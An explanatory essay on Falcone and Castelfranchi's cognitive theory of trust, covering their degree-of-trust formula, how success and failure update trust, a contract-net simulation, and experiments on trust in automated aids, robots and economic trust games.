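# Falcone and Castelfranchi on how trust changes through experience and through trust itself

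## What Falcone and Castelfranchi mean by trust

Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi are researchers at Italy's National Research Council who have worked since the 1990s on a theory of trust. The theory is intended to apply to both people and artificial agents, which are programs that pursue goals with some independence. One agent, the trustor (A), wants a result and leaves the action that should produce it to another, the trustee (B). The task is the action together with the result A wants from it. A cannot be certain that B will produce the result, and the theory concerns what A has to believe to rely on B anyway.

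Castelfranchi has taught cognitive psychology and artificial intelligence at the University of Siena. Falcone received a volume of essays in his honor. One of them, *Essay in honor of Rino Falcone* (2025), discusses trust in cognitive architectures, which are computer models of how a mind is organized.

The two published an early version of their model in 1998, in *Principles of trust for MAS* (multi-agent systems, in which several such programs interact). The paper lists the beliefs and goals that make up trust and derives a degree of trust from them. *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) defends the model against economists and game theorists. In a 2001 paper, they examined how A's reliance on B can itself change B's trustworthiness, and how trust spreads from one agent to others. *Trust Dynamics* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2004) combines the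 effect of trust on trust with an account of how A learns from B's successes and failures. They returned to both themes in the sixth chapter of *Trust Theory* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2010), the book that sums up the project.

### Trust as a probability

Falcone and Castelfranchi oppose a simple and plausible view that the sociologist Diego Gambetta proposed in 1988. He defined trust as a level of subjective probability, meaning A's own estimate of how likely B is to perform some action. Calling B trustworthy means that this estimate is high enough for A to consider cooperating.

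Williamson (1993), in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, drew the obvious consequence. If trust is a probability, economists already have a word for it, and they can drop "trust" from their accounts of commerce. One of his examples, borrowed from the sociologist James Coleman, concerns a Norwegian shipowner who needed money to pay for repairs at an Amsterdam shipyard. He telephoned Hambros, a merchant bank in London, which lent him £200,000 with no contract and no paperwork. Coleman described this as trust and then analyzed it as a bet. The bank should lend if

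$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{L}{G}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the owner repays, $L$ is what the bank loses if he does not, and $G$ is what it gains if he does. Had the bank stood to earn £20,000 on the loan, it would have needed $p$ above 10/11, or about 91 percent. Williamson refined the calculation (Hambros knew the shipowner best and had the best prospect of future business with him) and asked what was left over for the word "trust" to explain. He thought nothing was.

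Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, agrees with Williamson on this and adds that it makes no difference how A arrived at the estimate. A banker who lends on a gut feeling still has an expectation and accepts a risk, so on Gambetta's definition "trust" is still just another word for the same thing. Cohen finds definitions of this kind throughout the management literature.

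Castelfranchi and Falcone also concede that if trust were only subjective probability, the notion would be redundant and even misleading. But they deny that trust is only that. A's probability must have a source, and they say that Williamson doesn't explain where it comes from.

To show this, they take up another of his examples, a girl who risks assault by accepting a young man's company, and add an anxious father whose son attends the young man's school. The father would ask his son about the young man's education, character and morality, rather than for the probability of an assault. He would not care about the young man's artistic talent or the color of his car. Someone who has only the probability cannot explain why some of these facts should change it and others should not, or why a promise or a course of training would change it too.

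This is a little unfair to Coleman. When he tells the shipowner's story, he mentions the banker's belief in the man's honesty and, separately, in his ability to repay. But his inequality uses a single $p$ for both.

To see whether anything goes wrong when A keeps only the $p$, take an everyday case that Cohen uses, in which a friend, B, has agreed to collect A's children from school. Suppose A puts the chance of success at 45 percent. B may be an excellent driver who never forgets, but roadworks close the only route about half the time. Or the roads may be clear, but B forgets about half the time. Castelfranchi and Falcone draw two conclusions from cases like these, one more secure than the other.

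First, A may decide differently in the two cases even though the probability is the same. Some people will send a reliable friend into bad conditions but refuse to send an unreliable one into good conditions. The 2000 paper presents this psychological claim as a possibility ("there might be different heuristics or different personalities") and offers no data. An economist could also reply that such people are making a mistake, since the children are equally likely to be left waiting.

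Knowing why B might fail also helps A improve the odds, even if A decides purely by calculation. If the road is the problem, A can ask the school to keep the children an extra half hour. If B's memory is the problem, a phone call at two o'clock will help and the extra half hour probably won't. If A knows only the figure of "45 percent", A can't choose between these remedies. Williamson's rational lender therefore needs to know the parts as well as the total, which seems enough to answer the charge that a theory of the parts adds nothing.

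Cohen disagrees with both camps about whether the parts deserve the name "trust". On his definition, A trusts B when A relies on B's commitment to do the task. A firm that skips the contract because it knows the other side stands to make a large profit is therefore betting rather than trusting, even if its estimate of the other side is subtle and well founded. Castelfranchi and Falcone would not take this as a criticism, since they had already described trust as a bet in 1998. They have also kept the rest of their position, still calling for a "non-reductive definition" in *Trust* (2020).

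### The beliefs behind it

For Castelfranchi and Falcone, trust is a state of A's mind, directed at B and at a particular task. It requires a goal, because an agent that wants nothing has nothing to rely on anyone for. Beyond the goal it consists of beliefs. In the school example A believes the following:

- **Competence:** B is able to do it. B can drive and knows which gate the children come out of.
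- **Willingness:** B has decided to do it and intends to.
- **Persistence:** B will stick to the intention and has no serious conflict that would change B's mind at a quarter to three.
- **Self-confidence:** B knows that B can do it. The authors remark that it is difficult to trust someone who does not trust himself.
- **Dependence:** A needs B for this, or at least does better by relying on B than by not relying on B.

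The 2000 paper lists two more beliefs. "Disposition" is the belief that B will actually do what A needs. When B has a mind, this is a belief about B's willingness and persistence. "Fulfilment" is the belief that the result will come about. A can hold this belief without trusting anyone in particular. For example, A can expect the children to get home somehow without knowing who will bring them.

Falcone and Castelfranchi call A's beliefs about B's competence and disposition internal trust. External trust covers the circumstances, such as the state of the roads, the tools B has, and the chance that someone interferes. More of one kind can make up for less of the other. In safe conditions A can give the task to someone A trusts less, and A can send a highly trusted B into worse conditions with less supervision.

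When A relies on a contract or monitoring, Castelfranchi and Falcone say that A still trusts, but that more of A's trust now rests on the environment and less on B. This differs from the common view that contracts and monitoring replace trust where it is missing. Cohen holds the opposite view, that A has not trusted B at all insofar as A needs a contract to compel B. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "trust", but Castelfranchi and Falcone's usage has the practical advantage of describing a change of safeguards and a change of opinion about B within the same sum.

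### The formula and the threshold

Castelfranchi and Falcone turn the beliefs into a number between 0 and 1, the degree of trust (DoT). Each belief has a degree of credibility (DoC), which is how strongly A holds it. For a task $\tau$,

$$DoT_{AB\tau} = DoC_A[Opp_B] \times DoC_A[Ability_B] \times DoC_A[WillDo_B]$$

*Opp* is the belief that circumstances give B the opportunity to act, *Ability* is the belief that B is competent, and *WillDo* is the belief that B will perform the action. When B is an agent with intentions, *WillDo* is itself a product of two beliefs A holds, that B intends the action and that B will persist. Self-confidence and dependence are on the list of beliefs but have no terms of their own.

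Suppose A is fairly sure of everything and gives each of the three factors 0.9. Then

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$$

Three high values have multiplied to a trust of less than three quarters. If A instead gives 0.9 to intention and 0.9 to persistence separately, *WillDo* falls to 0.81 and the total to about 0.66. One low value is enough to keep trust low, since the total can never exceed the smallest factor. The 45 percent in the school example is $0.5 \times 0.95 \times 0.95$, and it is the same whichever belief has the 0.5.

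Falcone and Castelfranchi treat trust as a matter of degree. They disagree with the psychologist Morton Deutsch, who in 1958 confined trust to situations where the harm from disappointment would exceed the benefit from success. They see no reason for trust to begin only at that point, since small everyday risks call for some trust and larger risks call for more. But A must either delegate the task or not, and the decision depends on a threshold, the lowest degree of trust at which A will delegate. If the threshold is 0.7, A's trust of 0.729 is enough and B gets the job, but if it is 0.75, A makes other arrangements.

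Coleman's inequality already gives such a threshold from the stakes alone. A trust of 0.729, read as a probability, justifies the bet as long as the possible loss is less than about 2.7 times the possible gain. Castelfranchi and Falcone add a personal element, since one of two trustors with the same stakes and the same trust of 0.729 may be more willing to accept risk. They also allow for an "acceptable damage" limit, beyond which A refuses to risk an outcome however unlikely it is and however much A would gain. A parent might rule out a driver on these grounds without calculating anything. Coleman's rule has no such limit, so a small enough chance of failure always justifies the bet.

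Within limits, a better B can make up for worse conditions. With a threshold of 0.7, A needs an internal trust of only about 0.71 when conditions are near-perfect (0.98), but 0.875 when they drop to 0.8. If conditions fall below 0.7, no B is good enough.

All of this depends on an assumption that Falcone and Castelfranchi state in one line: the degrees of credibility are independent of one another. This is a strong assumption, and their own discussion gives reasons to doubt it. They point out that when A trusts B's abilities, A also trusts B to notice problems on the way and to create opportunities, so belief in *Ability* should raise belief in *Opp*. Willingness and ability are probably correlated too, if people who doubt their skill are quicker to give up.

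If the three 0.9s are read as probabilities, the chance of success depends on how much the ways of failing overlap. If they never overlap, so that B is unwilling only on days when the road is open and B is able, the chance is 0.7. If they overlap completely, it is 0.9. The product, 0.729, assumes that the factors are independent and is near the bottom of that range. A trustor with a threshold of 0.75 would therefore turn down some trustees whose real chance of success is well above it. A could avoid this error by estimating each factor on the supposition that the others hold, for example how likely B is to turn up given that the road is open and B can drive, but the 2000 paper does not set the factors up that way. In later work, Falcone and Castelfranchi allow any function that rises with each of the beliefs, which avoids assuming independence but no longer gives a definite number.

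### Trustworthiness and delegation

The degree of trust is a state of A's mind and may not match B's actual trustworthiness. In their 2001 paper, Falcone and Castelfranchi define trustworthiness as an increasing function of two ratios, B's ability and B's willingness. Ability is B's successes divided by B's attempts. Willingness is the number of times B performed the action divided by the number of times B declared an intention to. If B has said "I'll fetch them" 25 times, set out 20 times and come back with the children 18 times, B's willingness is 0.8 and ability is 0.9. The definition does not specify how to combine the two ratios. Multiplying them gives 0.72, which is B's rate of success per promise.

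This definition leaves out opportunity, one of the three factors in the degree of trust, so the two quantities do not quite match. Suppose A correctly estimates each factor at 0.9. A's degree of trust is then 0.729, while B's ability and willingness alone multiply to 0.81, so A seems to underrate B despite having made no mistake. The omission also distorts the ability ratio. If a closed road stops B one afternoon, that counts as a failed attempt and lowers B's measured ability. Yet the same paper also refers to B's trustworthiness *within* a given situation, which suggests a broader notion, the actual probability that B will carry out the task in those circumstances, whatever A believes. A's degree of trust should be compared with this probability.

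When A acts on trust, A delegates, which means that A makes part of a plan depend on what B does. Falcone and Castelfranchi call trust the mental counterpart of delegation, and they distinguish weak delegation from strong delegation. In weak delegation, A counts on something B will do anyway, without a request or an agreement. For example, a neighbor walks her daughter to school at eight every morning, and A sends a son out at the same time because an adult will be at the crossing. In strong delegation, A relies on B through an explicit agreement that both know of, as when a friend agrees to collect A's children at three.

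Cohen would call only the arrangement with the friend trust, because the neighbor has made no commitment to A. Falcone and Castelfranchi count both as trust, and the beliefs about ability, persistence and circumstances also apply to the neighbor. Their willingness ratio does not fit her well, because she has never declared an intention to be at the crossing and the ratio therefore has no denominator. A has to judge her willingness from her habits. The friend also knows from the start that A is relying on the arrangement, which can change what the friend does, while the neighbor may never find out that A is relying on her.

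## How success and failure change trust

In *Trust Dynamics*, Falcone and Castelfranchi claim that the effect of a success or failure on A's trust depends on what A decides caused it. If the friend who agreed to collect A's children at three comes back without them, then on their account A first works out why, and A's trust in the friend changes accordingly. They reject as "trivial" the idea that A simply trusts the friend a little less after a failure and a little more after a success.

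Psychologists call this step attribution. Falcone and Castelfranchi take two distinctions from the psychological literature on it, in a passage that Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre quote in their chapter of *Trusting Agents for Trusting Electronic Societies*, a volume that Falcone, Barber and colleagues (2005) edited. A cause may lie inside B or in the environment, and it may be occasional or stable. In the school example, the four combinations might look like this:

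| | Occasional | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside B** | B had a migraine | B is a poor driver |
| **In the environment** | A burst pipe closed the road | The road floods every winter |

A has little reason to expect trouble tomorrow if the cause was a migraine or a burst pipe, but does have reason to expect it if the cause was poor driving or a road that floods every winter.

### Updating a single number

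Falcone and Castelfranchi say that anyone who treats trust as just a number must take the simple view. A typical numerical rule moves trust a fixed fraction of the way toward 1 after a success and toward 0 after a failure. If the fraction is a tenth and A's trust is 0.729, a failure lowers it to 0.656 and a success raises it to 0.756. In 1999, Catholijn Jonker and Jan Treur published a formal analysis of rules that turn a history of good and bad experiences into a level of trust.

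Such rules need no theory of what B is like, and if B and the circumstances stay the same, A's trust will settle around B's actual rate of success. They work less well when either changes, because the number representing A's trust doesn't record what the earlier successes and failures depended on.

### One failure with three possible causes

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Falcone and Castelfranchi. The trust formula multiplies three beliefs, about opportunity, ability and willingness. A starts with 0.9 for each, which gives 0.729. After B fails, A lowers one belief to 0.6. The next time A needs B, the roads are unusually clear, so A puts opportunity at 0.95.

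| A blames | Trust after the failure | Trust next time |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.486 | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.77 |
| B's ability | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.486 | 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.51 |
| B's willingness | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.486 | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 0.51 |

Right after the failure, A's trust is the same whatever A blames. With a threshold of 0.7, A will send B again on the clear day only if A blamed the circumstances. Blaming B's ability and blaming B's willingness give the same result on the clear day, but the results differ when the task changes to picking up a parcel on foot. If A blamed B's driving, trust returns to 0.77, because driving no longer matters. If A blamed B for not bothering to turn up, trust stays at 0.51, because B may not bother about the parcel either.

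Trust can also fall after a success. Suppose B brings the children home, but A learns that B went to the wrong gate and found them only because another parent happened to walk past with them. If A lowers the estimate of B's ability to 0.7, trust drops from 0.729 to 0.567. A failure can also raise trust. If a closed road stopped B, and B left the car and tried to get there on foot, A might raise the estimate of B's willingness from 0.9 to 0.97. On an ordinary day, A's trust in B would then be 0.786, higher than before the failure.

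Boella and van der Torre add that they would not increase trust in B if B kept a promise only because it happened to suit B, since next time it may not.

A could replace the single number for each friend with several, one for each kind of situation. This works if A has enough experience, but two kinds of road and five kinds of errand already make ten records for each friend, and most of them will be nearly empty. Attributing a result to its cause lets A apply one afternoon's evidence to errands B has never run. But a mistake about the cause then does more harm, because A carries it over to all those errands too.

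### The contract-net simulation

Falcone and Castelfranchi compared the two approaches in a computer simulation built with Giovanni Pezzulo and Gianguglielmo Calvi. Falcone, Pezzulo and colleagues (2004) presented it in *Why a cognitive trustier perform better*, at the same New York conference as *Trust Dynamics*, and described it fully in *Contract Nets for Evaluating Agent Trustworthiness* (2005). In a contract net, one agent announces a task, other agents offer to do it, and the first agent picks one of them.

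Each experiment had six agents. The program gave every agent a random ability score for each task and one random willingness score for all tasks. It also made the environment help or hinder particular agents at particular tasks. An agent given a task got between one and ten tries, depending on its willingness. Each try succeeded with a probability equal to the agent's ability, adjusted for the environment. Three successful tries completed the task and earned the trustor a credit.

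The trustors differed in how they chose among the offers. The statistical trustor picked the agent with the best record of completed tasks, after spending the first half of the run building up those records. The cognitive trustor combined the agent's ability and willingness, and in one version the environment as well. Other trustors looked only at ability, looked only at willingness, or chose at random. Falcone and colleagues ran the comparison 250 times with 100 tasks. In a variant that required five successful tries instead of three, the scores were:

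| How the trustor chose | Score |
|---|---|
| At random | 26.24 |
| By ability only | 40.58 |
| By willingness only | 48.00 |
| By past record (statistical) | 49.86 |
| By ability and willingness (cognitive) | 57.08 |
| By ability, willingness and environment (cognitive) | 61.43 |

The program gave the cognitive trustor the true values of these qualities, which makes the ranking less impressive than if the trustor had worked them out itself. Because the cognitive trustor never learned, success and failure never changed its trust, so the simulation doesn't test attribution. The agents also made honest offers, and the three factors that the cognitive trustor considered were the same ones that determined who succeeded. Falcone and colleagues concede that a win under these conditions is "quite predictable".

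They therefore added errors to the cognitive trustor's information. It still beat the statistical trustor when the errors reached 40 percent. This result is more interesting because it suggests that even a rough idea of the causes helps a good deal. But the statistical trustor was a weak comparison. As Falcone and colleagues describe it, it averaged each agent's record over different tasks and environments, even though an agent could be excellent at one task and very bad at another. Keeping a separate record for each task would have made the comparison fairer.

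One of their later experiments comes closer to showing how a trustor could learn why an agent succeeded or failed. Every agent had exactly ten tries. On each try, the program first tested whether the agent made an attempt and then whether the attempt succeeded, and the agent sometimes reported both results to the trustor. Suppose two agents each succeed twice on a task that requires three successes, but the first makes nine attempts and the second makes three. Both have failed, but from full reports the trustor could estimate an ability of about 0.22 and a willingness of 0.9 for the first agent, and 0.67 and 0.3 for the second. Falcone and colleagues used the reports only to let trustors withdraw a task that was going badly and reassign it, and left learning from the reports for future work.

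### What people do after a success or failure

D. Harrison McKnight and Peng Liu came closest to testing attribution in people. In *An Empirical Test of How Events Turn the Cognitive Gears of Trust* (2013), they compared a model in which trust grows in small increments with one in which an event changes trust only through attention, attribution and judgment. They found more support for the second model.

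For *A Cognitive Process Model of Trust Change*, McKnight, Liu and Pentland (2014) had 1,799 people read eight news briefs about a technology and rate their trust after each. The change in trust depended on whether people paid attention to the news, made sense of it and passed a threshold for changing their minds. It also depended on their loyalty to the vendor and the risk they saw in the technology. McKnight, Liu and Pentland (2020) reached a similar result in *Trust Change in Information Technology Products*, a survey of educated young adults. Most of the participants' perceptions of the product, such as its reputation, did not predict the change.

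These findings count against the idea that each event simply raises or lowers a trust score. But Falcone and Castelfranchi's claim requires that people who blame ability lose trust in ability while people who blame circumstances keep it, and the findings do not show this. The participants were also reading news about a product rather than relying on it for a task and seeing it fail.

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) tracked people's trust in an automated aid through many small successes and failures. They showed 75 participants 150 pictures and then tested their memory in 40 trials. In each trial, a participant chose which of two pictures had appeared before, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. The participant then rated their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0 to 100.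 The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group.

| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Good advice raised trust and bad advice lowered it, and the bad advice had the larger effect. A single-number rule would behave this way if it took bigger steps down than up. After the last trial, average trust followed the order of the aids' reliability, at 56.6 for the least reliable aid, 73.8 for the middle one and 81.6 for the most reliable. When people only have to learn how accurate an aid is, and its accuracy stays the same, they seem to manage without thinking much about causes.

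But the size of each change in trust also depended on the participant's own first answer. Good advice raised trust by 1.9 points when that answer was wrong and by 1.2 when it was right. Yang and colleagues call this a contrast effect and count it as a bias. It could also be a reasonable inference, because a picture the participant got wrong was probably hard, and being right about a hard picture is better evidence of ability than being right about an easy one. Bad advice lowered trust more when the participant's first answer was right, but this difference was only marginally significant.

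A second effect is harder to explain by attribution. When participants had the right answer and the aid gave bad advice, trust fell by 5.0 points if they followed the advice and by 3.7 if they ignored it. The aid made the same mistake in both cases, so the evidence about its ability was the same, but trust still fell more when the result was worse. The two groups may not be comparable, though, because participants chose whether to switch, and those who gave up a correct answer may have trusted the aid more to begin with. Yang and colleagues also never asked participants what had caused a failure, so their attributions can only be guessed from how their trust changed.

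The same is true of a December 2025 experiment with a four-legged robot, which Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues describe in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*. Thirty students worked with the robot on two tasks modeled on construction work. The robot fetched foam bricks in the first task and counted the bricks left in storage in the second. In each task it succeeded once and showed a glad face, then failed as the researchers had scripted. After failing, it showed a sad face, played an apology and asked for a second chance. The students filled in a 14-item trust questionnaire during the experiment.

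| Average trust (0–100) | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |

Trust before the first task was 65.3, so one failure lowered trust more than one success raised it. In the first task, the apology restored 44 percent of the lost trust, and in the second it restored 38 percent.

The individual questionnaire items support Falcone and Castelfranchi's view that trust has parts, since the students judged the robot's competence and warmth differently. When the robot failed to fetch the bricks, its rating for meeting the needs of the task fell from 86 to 41. A combined score for competence and consistency fell to the low 50s, while one for warmth fell only to the mid-60s. After the apology, warmth rose to the high 70s, but competence reached only the low 60s.

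Why the apology raised the competence score at all is harder to explain, since it didn't explain why the robot had failed. Some students may have taken the request for a second chance as a sign that the robot could do better, or their annoyance may have worn off. Every student received the apology, so there is no comparison group to show how much trust would have returned without it.

Naderi and colleagues also cite an earlier simulated construction experiment in which workers who blamed themselves for a failure kept more trust in the robot than workers who blamed the robot. Falcone and Castelfranchi would expect this pattern. The experiment does not establish whether the blame or the trust came first, though, because workers who already trusted the robot may have been more likely to blame themselves.

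### When A cannot tell the cause

One outcome often says very little about its cause. Take A's three beliefs of 0.9 again, read them as independent probabilities, and suppose A knows only that B failed. The chance of failure was 1 − 0.729 = 0.271, and the chance that the road was the problem is therefore

$$\frac{0.1}{0.271} \approx 0.37$$

The figure is the same for ability and for willingness. The three figures add up to more than 1 because two things can go wrong on the same afternoon. If A learns from the traffic reports that the road was open, the figures for ability and willingness each rise to about 0.53, and A still has no reason to suspect one more than the other.

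A could instead spread the blame evenly by lowering all three beliefs to about 0.786, which again gives a trust of 0.486. On the clear day with opportunity at 0.95, trust would then be about 0.59, between the 0.77 and the 0.51 that follow from blaming one cause. This avoids guessing the cause, but it loses most of the advantage that three beliefs have over a single number. To get that advantage, A needs something like the reports in the simulation, which show what B attempted as well as the outcome.

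When people do assign blame, they make predictable mistakes. According to Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory*, they give too much weight to a person's character, and they tend to credit themselves for success but blame circumstances for failure. A meta-analysis of 69 studies found that this second tendency is moderate and depends on conditions. A parent who told B the wrong gate is therefore likely to conclude that B is careless, while B is likely to blame the traffic.

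In the robot experiment, Naderi and colleagues also compared the five students with the most favorable attitudes to robots with the five with the least favorable. Those with favorable attitudes lost only a little trust after a failure. The others lost more, and their trust fell further after the apology in the first task. The groups are too small to prove much, but the difference fits the worry that people interpret a failure to suit what they already think.

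The most serious danger is that A can excuse B forever. If A is fond of B, A may blame the first failure on traffic, the second on a flat tire and the third on a diversion. These causes are all occasional and lie outside B's ability and willingness, so A has no reason to lower any belief, and trust stays at 0.729 however often B leaves the children waiting. The simple rule that moves trust a tenth of the way toward 0 after each failure is safer here because it ignores excuses, and five failures in a row would bring A's trust down to 0.43.

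The trust formula doesn't prevent this, because it combines A's beliefs but has no rule for revising them. But A can check the formula's result against a count of outcomes. If 0.729 were B's real chance of success and the afternoons were independent, five failures in a row would happen about once in 700 times. Each excuse may be believable by itself, but at those odds A should doubt the 0.729. Even if all five excuses are true, A has been too optimistic about the circumstances and should lower the value for opportunity, which lowers trust in B for this task without blaming B.

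## How relying on someone changes how trustworthy they are

Falcone and Castelfranchi also claim that A's reliance on B can change B's actual trustworthiness. A's trust is self-fulfilling if this reliance makes B more likely to carry out the task, and self-defeating if it makes B less likely to. In the self-defeating case, A may have been right about B until A relied on B.

### When B finds out

Weak delegation, in which A counts on something B will do anyway, can also have this effect, because B may discover the reliance and react to it. Suppose the neighbor walks her daughter to school at eight, and A correctly puts the chance of her being at the crossing at 0.8. After a few weeks, she notices that A's son always turns up when she does and works out why, but A still thinks she doesn't know.

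She may adopt A's goal and walk down to the crossing to see the boy across even on a morning when her daughter is ill, which raises the real chance to perhaps 0.95. Or she may resent serving as an unpaid crossing guard and start leaving at ten to eight, which lowers it to perhaps 0.4. Either way, A's estimate is still 0.8, which was correct a month ago, because A has seen no reason to revise it. The first time she fails to appear, A will probably assume that she is running late, because A doesn't know that she has anything to react to.

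Whether B responds to A's reliance with help or resentment probably depends on how B sees it. Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo (2007), in *The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust*, compare two people who have been imposed on. One finds a note from a neighbor who has gone away for the weekend on impulse and wants the cat fed, an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. The other is a peasant whom an escaped prisoner of war trusts not to give him away. The peasant risks far more, but may be more willing to help because the prisoner so plainly needs it. They suggest that if B has no sympathy or respect for A, B may see A's confidence as taking B for granted.

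### When both of them know

In strong delegation, A and B both know about the reliance, so A can try to foresee B's response before asking. An agreement usually makes B more trustworthy. A friend who has promised to collect the children at three will plan the afternoon around it and would have to explain a failure. But if A asks the friend to sign a contract with a penalty for lateness, the favor becomes a job, and the friend may do no more than the contract requires.

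B may also notice A's doubts, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call diffidence. A phone call at two o'clock is an easy way to remind a forgetful friend, but the friend also learns from it that A expects trouble. Some friends would lose confidence or take offense, while others would make a point of arriving ten minutes early.

In 2001, Falcone and Castelfranchi built these responses into a decision rule. A takes the present degree of trust, adds or subtracts the effect that A expects delegation to have on B, and delegates if the result exceeds the threshold. Here is the rule with a threshold of 0.70 and made-up values for the rest:

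| Trust before delegating | Expected effect of delegating | Trust after the effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | +0.15 | 0.75 | Delegate |
| 0.60 | +0.05 | 0.65 | Don't delegate |
| 0.80 | −0.15 | 0.65 | Don't delegate |
| 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.75 | Delegate |

In the first and third rows, A does the opposite of what A would do based on present trust alone. A gives the task to someone who is not yet trustworthy enough, or keeps it from someone who would have been trustworthy enough if A had not asked. A can also run the calculation separately for each way of asking, since a friendly request, a request followed by a phone call and a signed contract may each affect the same friend differently.

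Falcone and Castelfranchi add that A can show trust strategically, to build B's self-confidence. Under the rule, A should not delegate to a trainee in the second row, at 0.60 with an expected gain of 0.05. But if A's show of trust will also make the trainee better at the next twenty tasks, A may reasonably accept a worse chance on this one. The rule covers only one task, so A would have to count the later benefit separately, for example by lowering the threshold.

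The 2001 paper contains no data and leaves its functions unspecified, so A has to estimate the 0.15 some other way. This is a serious gap because a hopeful trustor at 0.60 needs to imagine a gain of only a little over 0.10 to justify asking, and the paper gives no way to distinguish a realistic gain from a wishful one.

### Experiments on trust

Economists call the self-fulfilling effect trust responsiveness. Pelligra (2010), in *Trust Responsiveness. On the Dynamics of Fiduciary Interactions*, describes it as the principle that trustful actions can motivate people to behave in a trustworthy way. Bacharach and colleagues instead define B as trust responsive if B becomes more likely to do what A hopes because B believes that A expects it.

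They tested this in Oxford with 80 people, mostly students, who played for small amounts of money. Half were trustors and half were trustees, and each played four rounds with four different partners, which made 160 plays in all. If A trusted B and B honored the trust, both gained £3. If A trusted B and B did not honor it, A lost £3 and B gained £4.50, so B always had a financial reason to let A down. The game had three versions, which differed only in what happened if A decided not to trust:

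- **Gratuitous:** A got nothing and B got £3 anyway, so B had nothing to gain from A's trust if B meant to honor it.
- **Kind:** Neither got anything, so A's trust gave B a chance to earn money.
- **Needy:** A lost £1.50 and B got nothing, so A also had a reason to need B.

A began each round by stating the chance that B would honor the trust. B then saw the average of what the other three trustors in the session had stated, and guessed what A had stated. The researchers paid people for accurate statements and guesses. They hid A's statement from B because A would otherwise have had a reason to exaggerate, which is a less benevolent form of strategic trust. A and B then made their choices at the same time, so B was reacting to what B thought A expected, without having seen A trust anyone.

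| Game | A trusted | B honored the trust | Estimated chance that B honors it, if B thinks A's confidence is 0% | The same, if B thinks it is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratuitous | 33% | 27% | 21% | 21% |
| Kind | 52% | 40% | 21% | 70% |
| Needy | 61% | 52% | 21% | 92% |

The last two columns come from a curve the researchers fitted to the choices, allowing for a few participants who seemed to be choosing for unrelated reasons. In the Kind and Needy games, trustees who thought their partners expected more of them were much more likely to honor the trust.

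The Kind game also shows how the effect could change a decision. A stands to gain or lose £3, so trusting B pays only if B is more than 50 percent likely to honor the trust. Overall, 40 percent of trustees honored it, so an A who knew only this figure should have kept the money safe. But on the fitted curve, B is more likely than not to honor the trust once B estimates A's confidence at above about 61 percent. If A could credibly show that much confidence, the first row of Falcone and Castelfranchi's rule would apply, because B would become trustworthy enough as a result of A's delegating.

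This assumes that B's belief about A's confidence causes B's choice, but the choice could instead cause the belief. Someone who already intends to be honest may assume that everyone expects honesty, and so report a high guess without being influenced by A. Bacharach and colleagues reply that such projection should produce the same curve in all three games, whereas they found three different ones.

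That reply is weaker than it looks, because the flat line for the Gratuitous game is the least secure part of the results. In the raw data, trustees who honored the trust had made higher guesses than those who did not, by 47 percent in the Gratuitous game and 44 percent in the Kind game. B's guess also had a significant effect in the Gratuitous game in the researchers' first statistical model, and that effect disappeared only as they removed variables. The experiment provides good evidence that perceived confidence and trustworthiness go together, but weaker evidence that they do so only when trusting is kind.

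In *Is Mistrust Self-Fulfilling?*, Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales (2009) studied mistrust instead of trust. Participants who saw that someone expected little of them behaved in an untrustworthy way. Projection is a less plausible explanation here, because the participants saw the expectation instead of guessing it. Reuben and colleagues attribute the result to guilt aversion, meaning that people dislike disappointing someone but can't disappoint a person who expected nothing.

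Guilt is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Bacharach and colleagues distinguish B's reluctance to see A lose out from B's wish to keep A's good opinion, which B might have even without caring about A's money. In *The complex relationship between trusting and being trustworthy*, Falcone and Miceli (2012) distinguish three mental processes by which a trustor's trust can make the trustee more trustworthy. The difference matters to A because a trainee who tries harder out of guilt has not become more skilled, while one who gains self-confidence may stop making nervous mistakes. If the trainee lacks skill, a show of confidence that works only through guilt will make the trainee feel worse without preventing another failure.

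### Experiments on control

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied what happens when A protects against B's failure. One participant, the principal, benefited from the work of another, the agent. Before the agent chose how much to do, the principal could impose a minimum or leave the choice free. Most agents did less when the principal imposed the minimum. When asked how the control felt, most of those who had done less said they took it as a signal of distrust.

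Control did not always leave the principal worse off, though. A minimum makes the laziest agents do more but discourages the willing ones, and its overall effect depends on how high it is. Suppose that eight of ten agents would freely do 30 units of work and the other two would do none, for an average of 24. A minimum of 5 might offend the eight into doing only 15 each while forcing the other two up to 5, which would lower the average to 13. A minimum of 25 would get at least 25 from everyone, however offended they were, so the principal would do slightly better than with no minimum.

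The effect seems to be real but sensitive to the setting. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one replication, by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues in 2012, and classes the outcome as mixed. They say, however, that they "largely confirm the existence of hidden costs of control" after four repetitions and an extension. Also in 2012, Kessler and Leider found that when people cooperate under an informal agreement, a minimum that both sides have agreed on often does not reduce effort. This supports Falcone and Castelfranchi's separation of commitment from contract, since B may accept a rule that B helped to make but resent the same rule when A imposes it.

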